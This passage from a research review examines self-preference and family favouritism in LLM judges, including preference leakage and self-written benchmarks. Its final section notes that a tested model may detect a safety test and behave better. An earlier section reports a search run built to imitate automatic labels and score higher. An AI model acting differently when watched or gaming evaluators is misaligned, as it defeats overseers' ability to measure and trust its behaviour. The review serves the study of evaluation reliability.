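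Roytburg and colleagues also retested reasoning and found that it did not reliably reduce the extra preference. With the Qwen models, and on the factual questions in general, reasoning seemed to increase it. These results are compatible with the improvement Chen and colleagues found. Suppose a judge without reasoning supports its own wrong answers 50% of the time and other models' wrong answers 40% of the time. If reasoning lowers these figures to 30% and 20%, the judge makes far fewer mistakes, but its extra preference is still 10 percentage points.

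### Answers of equal quality

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, looked for pairs of equally good answers. Twenty models answered 100 everyday requests. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were not among the twenty, scored every answer on five qualities, including accuracy and clarity. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25 points on a 10-point scale. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking both suggested cleaning a showerhead with a bag of vinegar, and their answers scored 9.25 and 9.375.

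Each model then compared its own answers with equally good ones from other models, in both orders. Yang and colleagues counted how often it picked its own answer both times. For a baseline, they showed it equally good answers from two other models, designated one as the target, and counted how often it picked the target both times. The bias is the first rate minus the second. It ranged from +0.307 to −0.229:

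| Judge | Picked its own answer both times | Baseline | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +0.307 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +0.226 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +0.024 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.9% | 27.1% | −0.151 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −0.229 |

Eight of the twenty models significantly favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear bias. The two DeepSeek models differ so much that a test of one version is a poor guide to the next. Being able to recognise a better answer did not prevent bias. Of the 13 models that picked a clearly better answer at least 80% of the time in a separate check, six had a sizeable bias towards their own answers and four had one against them.

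One problem with these measurements is that the two answers in a pair may not be equally good. GPT-5's and Gemini's scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the difference that Yang and colleagues allow within a pair. Three human experts grouped 1,000 of the answers by quality, and their groups agreed with the automatic labels for only 79.8% of pairs, though these were deliberately difficult cases. If GPT-5 and Gemini overrate Claude's answers, for instance, Claude will seem biased against itself when it is only a stricter judge.

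The other problem is that the baseline can't remove general preferences for length or style, although Yang and colleagues intend it to. Each pair of other models' answers enters the calculation twice, with each answer as the target once, so a preference for long answers helps the target as often as it hurts it. The baseline is just half the rate at which the judge gives the same verdict in both orders. LongCat's 43.4%, for example, means that its verdict stayed the same in about 87% of pairs. If LongCat prefers detailed answers and also writes them, the whole effect of that preference will look like self-preference. Comparing LongCat's verdicts with other judges' verdicts on the same pairs would show how much of the bias is a shared preference.

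To reduce the bias, Yang and colleagues had judges choose the better answer separately on each of the five qualities, then took the majority choice as the verdict. They tested this on four models that strongly preferred their own answers. The bias fell by 31.5% on average, but much of that came from LongCat, whose bias fell by 69.9%. The average reduction for the other three must have been between 10% and 19%, depending on how the overall figure was calculated. Splitting up the verdict may reduce the bias, whereas simply asking the judge to explain its reasoning sometimes made it slightly worse.

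### What the judge believes about authorship

Most of these experiments don't tell the judge who wrote each answer, so it can only guess which one is its own. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of actual authorship from the effect of telling the judge who wrote an answer.

One experiment removed writing style by having ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, choose story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences. Each model chose 20 elements and repeated this 30 times. A simple classifier could tell which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance, so the models had recognisable tastes. The same ten models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence.

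Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher scores on average. The largest gap was 1.09 points, for Kimi K2.6, but most other judges also rated Kimi's selections highly. Chae and colleagues therefore used a statistical model to adjust for each judge's strictness and the quality of each model's selections, and left out two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. The average self-preference was then 0.003 points, effectively zero.

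Individual judges can be biased even when the average self-preference is zero. When the researchers kept all ten judges and let the effect differ between them, they again found no significant self-preference on average, but the effect varied widely, with a standard deviation between judges of 0.41 to 0.63 points, depending on the quality scored. Some judges may have favoured their own selections while others marked theirs down, much as in the results of Yang and colleagues.

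In the second experiment, each judge scored selections that carried one of two labels, "your own selection" or "another language model". Half of the labels were false. For each judge, the researchers paired its own selections with other models' selections that it had given almost the same scores without labels. The average scores were:

| Who really made the selection | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
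|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

All ten judges gave a selection a higher score when it was labelled as their own than when it was labelled as another model's. The difference was about 0.43 points, regardless of which model had made the selection. Compared with scores given without labels, Claude Opus 4.7 raised the scores of selections labelled as its own and left the others nearly unchanged, while GPT-5.5 lowered the scores of selections labelled as another model's and left those labelled as its own nearly unchanged. Six judges both raised scores under the "own" label and lowered them under the other label.

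The researchers had matched the selections on each judge's own scores, so the tiny difference between the rows does not show that real authorship has no effect. Only the first experiment tests for that effect. The second shows that a judge's belief about authorship is enough to change its scores.

The effect also appeared with full-length text, though it was weaker. The ten models wrote 90 research proposals, and Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrote them in a uniform style. Labelling a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by about 0.2 points on a 10-point scale, but lowered its feasibility score by 0.12. In Panickssery and colleagues' earlier experiment with summaries, swapping the labels reversed the preferences of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on one of two sets of news articles but made no clear difference on the other.

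### Three possible causes

A judge might score an unlabelled answer higher if it guesses that it wrote the answer, and the label experiment gives a rough idea of how much. Suppose a judge identifies authorship correctly 73.5% of the time, as GPT-4 did with pairs of summaries, and a guess affects its scores as much as a label does. It would treat 73.5% of its own answers and 26.5% of other models' answers as its own, a difference of 47 percentage points. With a label effect of 0.43 points, its own answers would gain about 0.47 × 0.43, or 0.2 points out of 7. That could change a close ranking, but it is small compared with most differences in quality. The gain would usually be smaller in single-answer grading, where authorship is harder to guess, and larger if the judge could see from the conversation that it had written the answer.

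Familiarity could explain self-preference even if the judge has no idea who wrote the text. Wataoka and colleagues found direct evidence for this explanation, because judges treated their own and other models' replies similarly when perplexity was similar. Chae and colleagues' results count against it, since their judges showed no average preference for their own selections even though each model selected in a characteristic way. But they never measured perplexity, and all the selections were drawn from the same ready-made sentences. Their experiment is therefore evidence against a preference for familiar choices of content, but it provides little evidence about familiar wording, which perplexity mostly measures. Familiar wording could still account for much of the extra preference that the Qwen models showed in Roytburg and colleagues' tests.

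On questions with a correct answer, the largest cause of self-preference is probably that judges can't detect their own errors. A judge without an answer key has to work out the answer again, and Tan and colleagues found that models repeat many of their errors. This would also explain why judges often accept other models' wrong answers to questions the judges themselves get wrong, and why reasoning lowers the rate of harmful self-preference most in mathematics.

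A judge that accepts more wrong answers on questions it can't solve can inflate its own test score, even if it treats every author alike. Suppose models A and B each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, and 5 of the questions they get wrong are the same. A then grades both models, one answer at a time. It grades accurately on the 80 questions it can solve, but accepts half of all wrong answers on the other 20, whoever wrote them. All 20 of A's wrong answers are on questions it can't solve, so it accepts 10 of them on average and scores 90. Only 5 of B's wrong answers are on those questions, so A accepts 2.5 of them on average and B scores 82.5, which is 7.5 points behind an equally good model. The baseline used by Roytburg and colleagues would show no favouritism here, because A is equally lenient with both models on the questions it can't solve.

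## Favouritism between related models

A test builder can stop a model from grading its own answers by choosing another judge, but the new judge may favour models related to it. This favouritism reaches further than the advantage a model gets from writing a test, which seems to be limited to that exact model. When Tang and colleagues changed which model wrote the test, the 19 other test-takers barely changed places.

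### Four kinds of relation

A judge and a test-taker can be related in four ways:

- They are the same model.
- One learned from the other's output. Developers often train a "student" model on answers from a stronger "teacher", and the two can come from different companies.
- They belong to the same series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, and probably share much of their design and training data.
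- They share only a developer, such as GPT-4o and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo.

A model can be related to other models in several ways at once. For example, Chen and colleagues used DeepSeek-trained Llama and Qwen models as judges, and each of these is related to models from two companies.

### Judges and their students

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether judges favour their own students, meaning models trained on the judges' answers. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers then trained copies of two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-14B, on each teacher's answers. They started from versions that had not been trained to follow instructions, so that the students would not already be influenced by other teachers. The students answered 1,305 questions from two public tests, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval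 2.0, and the teachers compared the students' answers in pairs.

The leakage score measures how much better a student does when its own teacher is the judge. Let W(i, j) be the win rate that judge j gives to the student of teacher i, and let A(i) be the average of W(i, i) and W(i, j). A(j) is the same average for the other student. The score for a pair of teachers is

½ × [(W(i, i) − A(i)) / A(i) + (W(j, j) − A(j)) / A(j)]

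Suppose GPT-4o's student beats Gemini's student 60% of the time when GPT-4o judges, but 40% of the time when Gemini judges. The 60% from its own teacher is a fifth higher than its average of 50%. The same is true of Gemini's student, so the leakage score is 20%. For two equally good students, the score is the gap between the judges in percentage points. If one student is much better, the same gap gives a higher score. For example, win rates of 80% and 60% for the better student give 24%.

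With Mistral students, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. The pattern was similar with Qwen students, at 27.9%, 21.9% and 1.7%. Every high score involves Gemini. Perhaps only Gemini favours its own student, or GPT-4o and Llama have similar preferences and each prefers the other's student to Gemini's. The score compares two judges with each other, so it can't distinguish these explanations, and a score near zero doesn't prove that both judges are neutral.

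Li and colleagues then varied the relation between the judge and the teacher, using only Mistral students and the GPT-4o and Gemini pair:

| Relation between judge and teacher | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge is the teacher | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| The teacher is a student of the judge, same prompts | 17.8% | 20.7% | 19.3% |
| The teacher is a student of the judge, new prompts | 18.3% | 26.3% | 22.3% |
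| Same series | 10.1% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
| Same developer, different series | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.8% |

The 23.6% in the top row is the effect of a judge grading its direct student. Li and colleagues call this row "same model", but no judge in this experiment grades its own answers. In the next two rows, the judge grades another Mistral model, which the judge's student has taught. The effect is nearly as strong as for direct students, and on AlpacaEval it is stronger.

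The drop to 8.9% and 2.8% is harder to interpret. The judges in the bottom row, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, were the oldest and probably the weakest. A judge that often chooses at random pushes every win rate towards 50%, which lowers the score however closely the models are related. The table also covers only one small student model and gives no margins of error. With 500 and 805 questions, chance alone could move a score by a few points, so the true score behind the 2.8% might well be zero.

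Recognition doesn't seem to explain why judges favour their students. When Li and colleagues showed judges one answer at a time and asked whether their own student had written it, the judges were right 41% to 53% of the time, about as often as by guessing. The students' answers carry clear traces of their teachers, since a small classifier trained to identify which of the three teachers a student had learned from was right 82.4% of the time. In a later run with a newer Gemini judge, the GPT and Gemini score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the answers to remove their style. Removing formatting or characteristic wording had a slightly smaller effect, though any rewriting probably changes style, formatting and wording to some extent.

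Leakage also depended on how the student learned. When the teacher only chose the better of two answers the student had written, leakage averaged 5.2%. When the researchers mixed a teacher's answers with other training data, leakage rose as the teacher's share increased from 10% to 70%. They found no clear threshold below which it disappeared.

### Why a company name is a poor guide

Mistral 7B comes from a company with no corporate tie to OpenAI or Google. Choosing an independent judge by company name would therefore allow GPT-4o to judge any Mistral model, including one trained on GPT-4o's answers. It would also rule out GPT-3.5 Turbo as a judge of GPT-4o's outputs, although that kind of relation shows the weakest effect in the table.

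The problem also affects released models. Li and colleagues collected comparisons that people had already judged and in which one answer came from a model, such as Vicuna or Alpaca, trained on output from OpenAI's models. GPT-4's rate of wrongly choosing these models over better opponents was 17.8 percentage points higher than its rate of wrongly choosing the opponents. A general preference for some feature of these models' answers, such as length, could explain part of the gap.

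*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) found signs of similar links between models that describe images. Twelve models captioned 4,500 images and then scored all the captions. The researchers adjusted the average scores for each judge's strictness and each captioner's quality, and expressed the remainder in standard deviations. Four of the models came from different developers but were built on Qwen language models, and 9 of the 12 adjusted scores they gave each other were above average. LLaVA-1.5 also favoured two of its successors, by 1.4 and 1.3 standard deviations. One successor reuses a component and training data from LLaVA-1.5, and the other builds on resources from the first successor.

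A single unusual judge can shift these figures. Leaving out LLaVA-1.5, which scored Qwen2.5-VL's captions very low, raised Qwen2.5-VL's measured preference for its own captions from 0.49 to 0.93. The figures are therefore better evidence that such links exist than of how strong the links are.

### Judges that never grade themselves

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measured favouritism within four families of open-weight models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. For each of 194 prompts, a judge from each family compared the answers from every pair of families in both orders, which gave 9,312 verdicts. No judge graded its own answers.

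The obvious way to look for bias is to compare a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others. The Qwen judge gave Qwen 62.0% of the points available in its comparisons and the other families an average of 46.0%, an apparent bias of 16 points. The Yi judge gave Yi 49.7% and the others 50.1%, so it appears unbiased. But the panel as a whole rated Qwen's answers best and Yi's worst, and this comparison mixes quality with favouritism. Awuni and colleagues instead kept the answers fixed and changed the judge:

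| Family being judged | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other three | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 (5.6 to 11.1) |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 (5.0 to 10.3) |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 (5.0 to 10.2) |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 (0.7 to 6.0) |

(Rounding accounts for the small discrepancy in the Llama row.)

Yi and Qwen now show the same bias. The average over the four families is 6.7 points, with an interval of 5.3 to 8.4. This average slightly overstates how far each judge departs from neutrality, because the three comparison judges also favour their own families and mark the others down. If all four judges do so equally, each gives its own family about 5 points too many.

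The researchers counted a comparison as a tie if the judge's verdict changed when the answers swapped places, which also hides some favouritism. The verdict changed in 55.4% of comparisons. Among the stable verdicts, the average difference was 21.1 points. That figure isn't a better estimate, because far more of the stable verdicts came from Qwen than from Gemma, which changed its verdict 78.8% of the time.

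Differences in quality between individual answers don't seem to explain the family effect. On 248 comparisons where two human annotators had agreed, adding their verdict to the statistical model left the effect almost unchanged. But the annotators agreed on only 266 of 400 comparisons, so their verdicts are an imprecise measure of quality.

Familiarity is a more promising explanation. Answers from a judge's own family had a typical perplexity of about 2 for that judge, compared with about 4 for other families' answers. Accounting for this difference reduced the family effect by 61%. Judges may rate familiar text higher for some other reason, so the 61% reduction doesn't establish how much of the effect familiarity causes. But it suggests that the preference for predictable text that Wataoka and colleagues found extends to text from related models.

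Awuni and colleagues report that a panel with one judge from the same model family as one of the competitors reached a different result from a balanced panel in 18.5% of comparisons. Favouritism does not explain all of these differences, because swapping judges changes close verdicts even when no judge is related to a competitor.

### Relatives and yes-or-no criteria

A judge might show less favouritism if it only has to check specific facts. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins tested judges that answer yes or no to each criterion in a list, called a rubric. Some criteria were instructions that a program can check, such as "no commas". For others, the judge had to decide whether a piece of code would pass a given test. A third set came from HealthBench, a test of medical advice, and included matters of judgement such as tone.

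The researchers took the criteria that an answer had failed and counted how often the judge wrongly marked them as met. The family ratio divides this error rate for the judge's relatives, leaving out the judge itself, by the rate for unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means equal treatment. Six of the twelve judges, including at least one from each family, had these ratios (95% intervals in brackets):

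| Judge | Checkable instructions | Code | Medical advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.16 (0.63 to 1.75) | 11.91 (9.89 to 14.29) | 1.37 (1.31 to 1.44) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.50 (1.00 to 2.16) | 8.95 (7.76 to 10.29) | 1.10 (1.05 to 1.14) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.10 (0.90 to 1.37) | 1.62 (1.48 to 1.77) | 0.89 (0.84 to 0.95) |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.18 (1.07 to 1.29) | 1.18 (1.04 to 1.34) | 1.06 (1.02 to 1.09) |
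| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.11 (1.01 to 1.21) | 1.20 (1.17 to 1.23) | 0.72 (0.71 to 0.74) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03 (0.97 to 1.07) | 1.04 (1.01 to 1.07) | 1.10 (1.09 to 1.12) |

Most ratios are modest, and on medical advice the Llama and Claude judges were stricter with their relatives than with other models. The two OpenAI judges had unusually high ratios on code, partly because they rarely made mistakes. GPT-5 judged about 97% of all code criteria correctly. If it wrongly passed 1% of the tests that unrelated models failed, a ratio of 12 would mean that it wrongly passed 12% of the tests its relative failed.

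The intervals for code are probably too narrow because the calculation treats every verdict as separate evidence. The 5,685 tests come from only 177 problems, and one faulty program can fail many tests for the same reason.

Something other than favouritism may also explain the ratio for gpt-oss-120b. Its only relative in the study was GPT-5, and it was more lenient with GPT-5's code (8.95) than with its own (5.97). GPT-5 writes strong code, so the remaining faults may be harder to see. Pombal and colleagues grouped programs by how difficult all the judges found them, and GPT-5's ratio for its own code stayed well above 1 in all but the easiest group. They report this check only for the judges' own code, not for code by related models.

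A high ratio doesn't necessarily raise a relative's total score. On medical advice, GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 points out of 100 more than a panel of five models did, after correcting for its general strictness. By the same measure it gave gpt-oss-120b 1.5 points less, despite the ratio of 1.37, and gpt-oss-120b gave GPT-5 2.0 points less. The ratio counts only failures that the judge overlooks, whereas the total also drops when the judge rejects criteria that the answer met. (The panel included gpt-oss-120b, which may have hidden some favouritism between the two.)

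### A bias that leaves the ranking unchanged

*CSWBench* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) directly compared judges' scores with human ratings. Twelve models wrote Chinese stories in which the characters sometimes switch to English. Two of them, GPT-5.6-Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, also scored each story out of 20, and the published result is the average of their scores. Three people rated 180 of the short stories and 144 of the long ones. Subtracting the average human rating from a judge's score shows how much the judge overrated a story.

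On the short stories, GPT-5.6-Sol overrated its own work by 0.450 points more than the work of other developers' models (95% interval 0.170 to 0.682). For its relatives GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6-Terra, the excess was 0.522 points (0.378 to 0.667). The two figures are statistically indistinguishable, so preventing GPT-5.6-Sol from grading its own stories would have left a similar-sized bias towards its relatives.

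The DeepSeek judge showed no clear preference for its own stories, and neither judge showed one on the long stories. But the long-story results don't rule out a substantial bias, because the interval for GPT-5.6-Sol runs from −1.370 to 1.482. Jiang and colleagues tested for favouritism towards related models only where they had found that a judge preferred its own work, so they didn't test the DeepSeek judge for it.

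When the results were recalculated with GPT models scored only by the DeepSeek judge, the order of the twelve models stayed the same for both short and long stories.

A judge can be biased without changing the ranking. If the bias lifts all of a developer's models equally, their order among themselves stays the same, and only comparisons with other developers' models can be affected. Even then, the order doesn't change if the gap between the models is larger than the bias. Averaging a biased judge's scores with an unbiased judge's halves the bias. On the long stories, the lowest-scoring GPT model was 0.39 points ahead of the best DeepSeek model, so even a half-point bias in one of the two judges would not have reversed their order.

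The gaps between the short-story scores are too small for this explanation. GPT-5.5 came first with 15.54, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the best model from another developer, scored 15.30. Subtracting half of the 0.522-point excess, or 0.26 points, would leave GPT-5.5 with 15.28, just behind DeepSeek-V4-Flash, yet GPT-5.5 stayed first in the recalculation.

The likely reason is that the DeepSeek judge overrates GPT stories too. GPT-5.6-Terra averaged 15.41 and stayed ahead of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so the DeepSeek judge alone must have given it more than 15.30, which is at most 0.22 points below the GPT judge's score. Across all the human-rated short stories, the DeepSeek judge scored about 0.47 points lower than the GPT judge. This rough calculation combines a sample with the full results, but it suggests that much of the apparent family favouritism is a preference that both judges share and people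 don't. Replacing one judge with the other can't remove a shared preference, so the unchanged ranking is weak evidence that the ranking is right.

Changing the judge sometimes changes the winner. *ProactBench* (2026) tests whether assistants offer useful help that the user hasn't asked for. In a comparison of seven models on 50 conversations, GPT-5.5 came first when GPT-5.4 was the judge, but Qwen3.5-397B came first under both judges from other families. The sample is small, and the judges may simply have different standards.

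### What outsiders cannot know

Researchers can study favouritism between teacher and student models only if they know which models learned from which. Developers rarely disclose this, and Li and colleagues found few publicly documented pairs to examine on real leaderboards. In the image-caption experiment, Koyama and colleagues found that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 strongly favoured each other's captions. One model may have learned from the other's output, both may have learned from a common source, or they may have developed similar styles independently. The researchers could not determine the cause because the training data are secret.

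Outsiders can tell little about how closely two models are related, even when they know that the same company developed both. OpenAI's GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120b have different names and only the second is open-weight, but one may have been trained on the other's outputs, or both on much of the same data. Pombal and colleagues treat them as one family, but acknowledge that how to define and measure relatedness is an open question.

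Hidden relations between models can also make favouritism look smaller than it is. Suppose a judge misses 30% of the failures of related models and 20% of those of unrelated models, a true ratio of 1.5. If half of the models labelled unrelated were in fact trained on the judge's outputs, and the judge misses 30% of their failures too, the average for that group rises to 25% and the measured ratio falls to 1.2.

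Comparing several judges' scores for the same answers, as Awuni and colleagues did, can reveal favouritism even if nobody knows how the models are related. This works only if the judges' preferences differ. If all the judges learned from the same teacher model, they may all favour that teacher's other students, and comparing their scores would not reveal this.

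## When one model writes, judges and competes

Most of the studies so far looked at one role at a time. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues had a single model write a test, take it alongside two competitors, and grade all three sets of answers. The task was translation into English from Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo. Test builders have good reason to rely on one model for such languages, because little text exists to build a test from.

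### Three models grade each other's translations

Three models from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, each wrote 200 texts per language. Their instructions varied in topic, style and length to keep the texts diverse. All three models then translated every text, and the model that wrote a text graded all three translations of it from 1 to 6.

Xu and colleagues converted the grades into ranks for each text, with 1 as the best, and averaged them. A model's self-bias is its average rank on its own test minus its average rank on the other two models' tests. A negative value means that the model ranks itself higher than its peers rank it. These are the average ranks for Bemba:

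| Translator | Gemini's test | GPT's test | Claude's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 1.00 | 1.52 | 1.70 |
| GPT | 1.21 | 1.18 | 1.54 |
| Claude | 1.64 | 1.93 | 1.17 |

Claude's self-bias is 1.17 − (1.64 + 1.93)/2, or about −0.62. Claude comes first on its own test and last on both of the others. Gemini and GPT also come first on their own tests, and the same happens when the ranks are averaged over all four languages. Someone who used only one of these tests would conclude that the model running it was the best translator.

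The measure is less reliable for identifying which model is biased, because it uses the two peers' results as the baseline and those peers favour themselves too. GPT's rank on its own test (1.18) is almost the same as on Gemini's (1.21), so its self-bias of −0.20 comes almost entirely from Claude's test, where Claude took most of the first places.

Ties make this worse. If every text had a clear first, second and third, each column would add up to 6. The columns add up to between 3.85 and 4.63, so the models often gave equal grades, and tied translations must have shared the better rank. Suppose three equally good models always tie, except that A favours itself on its own test. On A's test, A ranks 1 and B and C rank 2. On the other two tests, all three rank 1. A's self-bias is 1 − 1 = 0, so its bias doesn't show, while B's is 1 − (2 + 1)/2 = −0.5, which wrongly suggests that B favours itself.

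The average over all three models doesn't have this problem, because it compares ranks on a model's own test with ranks elsewhere. It was −0.37 over the four languages and negative in each of them, although Gemini alone showed no self-bias in Kurdish. The researchers' significance tests treat each text as a separate observation. Żatuchin's reassignment test, which uses whole cells, allows only six assignments with three models, so its p-value can't fall below 0.17. The result is convincing for these three models, but three is too few to show how common self-bias is.

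### Writing alone, judging alone and both together

To isolate the effect of a model writing the test texts, the researchers replaced the model's grades with scores from MetricX-QE, an automatic translation scorer. Google developed both this scorer and Gemini, but a constant bias toward Gemini's translations would affect all three tests equally and cancel out. To isolate the effect of judging, the researchers had the models grade translations of texts that people had written.

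| Model | Writes the texts | Judges human-written texts | Writes and judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.124 | −0.302 | −0.261 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.239 | −0.443 | −0.294 |
| Claude Opus 4 | −0.093 | −0.303 | −0.550 |
| Average | −0.152 | −0.349 | −0.368 |

All three models favour themselves more when they write and judge than when they only write, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the two biases compound. The results for judging alone, in the middle column, make that doubtful, though Xu and colleagues report them separately because they use different texts. Gemini and GPT showed a larger bias when they only judged than when they did both. Claude showed a smaller one, and the averages for the two conditions are nearly the same.

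The comparison is rough because the texts differ and because MetricX-QE gives finer scores than a six-point scale, so it produces fewer ties and its ranks behave differently. Still, the table suggests that judging causes most of the problem. If so, having a different system grade the texts would help more than having a different one write them. It would not be enough, though, since an average bias of −0.15 remains when an outside metric does the scoring.

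### Is repetitive text the cause?

In the main experiment, the models wrote a reference translation along with each text, so they could avoid texts they couldn't translate. Writing the references made the tests easier. On MetricX-QE, where lower is better, translations of Gemini's Bemba texts scored 2.73 when Gemini also wrote references and 8.49 when it didn't. The difference was much smaller for GPT and Claude. But asking for the texts alone did not remove the bias, which averaged −0.51 for Bemba without references and −0.47 with them.

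Xu and colleagues propose a different cause: a model with a limited command of Bemba falls back on the same few patterns, which it handles better than its competitors do. To test this, they compared texts using chrF, a score based on shared sequences of characters. They compared each text with the five most similar texts by the same model, then with the five most similar by each of the other models. GPT's Bemba texts scored 37.8 against each other but about 32 against the other models' texts. Claude's gap was smaller, with scores of 38.6 and roughly 36. When the models wrote in English, there was no consistent gap.

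Some texts broke down into repetition. In an Aymara text about mobile phones, Gemini repeated one word more than 50 times. Gemini's own translation left out the repetition and ended with a sensible phrase about "various other activities". The researchers found heavy repetition in 22.3% of Gemini's Aymara and Bemba texts, compared with 5.8% of GPT's and none of Claude's.

Repairs like this can explain very little of the bias. The published percentages imply that Gemini removed the repetition from 12 of its 89 broken texts, while GPT removed it from 8 and Claude from 5, so Gemini gained at most a few texts out of 400. GPT had the largest bias from writing, even though it had far fewer broken texts.

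Repetition may still have a more general effect. The researchers compared each model's 50 most repetitive texts, its 50 most varied and 50 chosen at random. With MetricX-QE as the scorer, self-bias averaged −0.25 on the repetitive texts, −0.17 on the random ones and −0.11 on the varied ones. The selection may also have changed other things, such as text length, but this is good evidence that variety matters. Variety helped much less when the model that wrote the texts was also the judge. Choosing varied texts instead of random ones then reduced the average bias only from −0.40 to −0.37, even though it required writing four times as many texts as the test needed.

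The direction of translation made a much larger difference:

| Role (average of the three models) | Into English | From English |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the texts | −0.17 | 0.00 |
| Judges human-written texts | −0.35 | +0.01 |
| Writes and judges (Bemba and Aymara only) | −0.42 | +0.02 |

The first row fits the proposed cause, since models write more varied text in English. The second row does not fit it, because people wrote those texts in both directions. Repetitive model-written text therefore cannot explain why judges favoured themselves only for translations into English.

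Making the same misreading as translator and judge could explain it. If a model misunderstands a Bemba word, it mistranslates the sentence, and when it later judges the translation, it misunderstands the word again and misses the error. Such misreadings would largely disappear when the original is in English, which all three models understand well. Failure to detect one's own errors also seems to cause much of the self-preference in judges generally. Alternatively, the models may judge translations into Bemba and Aymara too poorly to prefer any model's. The experiment cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

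A second task used chatbot questions instead of translations. Each model wrote questions, and all three answered them. When the model that wrote the questions also judged the answers, self-bias averaged −0.07 for English questions, −0.06 for Korean and −0.26 for Bemba. This supports the idea that bias grows when models know a language less well, although GPT's self-bias was about −0.2 in all three languages.

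A near-zero result in a major language may reflect an easy test rather than neutral judges, because uniformly high scores leave almost no room for favouritism to show. When the models translated from Chinese into English, Gemini gave all three translators at least 5.998 out of 6. Each model still gave itself the highest average, by tiny margins, and a harder test might reveal more favouritism.

The practical danger is greatest when the competing models perform about equally well. When Gemini, GPT and Claude wrote and graded Bemba tests for Gemma 3, Mistral Large and Qwen3, all three ranked these open-weight models in that order. Gemma and Gemini both come from Google, but Gemma's rank on Gemini's test (1.13) was about the same as on GPT's (1.11) and Claude's (1.16).

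### Search systems that contain their own judge

The same circularity can arise in a test that the model didn't write. In search evaluation, a developer can build the judge into the system it will score. As described earlier, Dietz and colleagues used the Umbrela judge to reorder the results of search systems, and Umbrela's scores then overstated how much the systems had improved. The effect on the ranking of the systems was just as serious.

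They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, which equals 1 − 2d, where d is the share of system pairs that two rankings put in opposite order. For 60 systems as originally submitted, tau between the Umbrela ranking and the human ranking was 0.84, so the two disagreed on about 8% of pairs. After the reordering, tau fell to 0.63 and disagreement rose to 18%. Among the top 20 systems, which matter most to a researcher claiming a new record, tau was only 0.44, so the rankings disagreed on 28% of pairs.

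The metric rewards a system for placing the documents with the highest grades first. When every system sorts its documents by Umbrela's grades and is then scored with those same grades, every ranking looks nearly ideal. The systems' scores then differ only because they found different documents. A search engine would also look nearly ideal if its first ten results were declared relevant and it was then tested on those ten.

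The experiment is close to a worst case because the researchers sorted and scored with identical labels, whereas a developer who ran Umbrela separately would get slightly different ones. Some of the disagreement may also come from close scores rather than bias. Sorting by the same grades makes good systems more alike, and twelve of the best were within 0.04 of each other on human labels. Small differences in labelling can easily change the order of systems that close.

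A real submission that included a language-model judge showed a similar effect, however, scoring 0.81 with Umbrela's labels and 0.63 with human labels. *Judging the Judges* (Rahmani, Siro and colleagues, 2025) describes how two researchers deliberately built such a run by imitating how the automatic labels were made. It scored consistently higher under automatic than under human assessment.

A search test can be automated without this circularity. Dietz and colleagues describe how the design company Canva has a language model invent a document, some similar and dissimilar ones, and a query that a user might write to find the first document again. The correct result is known from the start, so no model has to judge relevance, and the search system contains no language model. The invented documents could still be unrealistic, so Canva later checks improvements with real users.

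### Safety tests with one model in every role

Tests of behaviour are harder to fix this way because they rarely have a single correct result. *Bloom* can use one model to write scenarios, play the user and judge the conversation. Its companion, Petri, works similarly but explores more freely. A researcher writes a short "seed instruction" describing a situation. According to Anthropic, an auditor model then talks to the model under test, invents tools and their results, and can rewind the conversation to try another approach. A judge scores the transcript. In the first release, Anthropic applied Petri to 14 models with 111 seed instructions.

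Favouritism could make models related to the evaluator look either better or worse, as with Opus 4.1 in Bloom. The model under test may also detect the test and behave better, and detection might be easier if a related model wrote the scenario.

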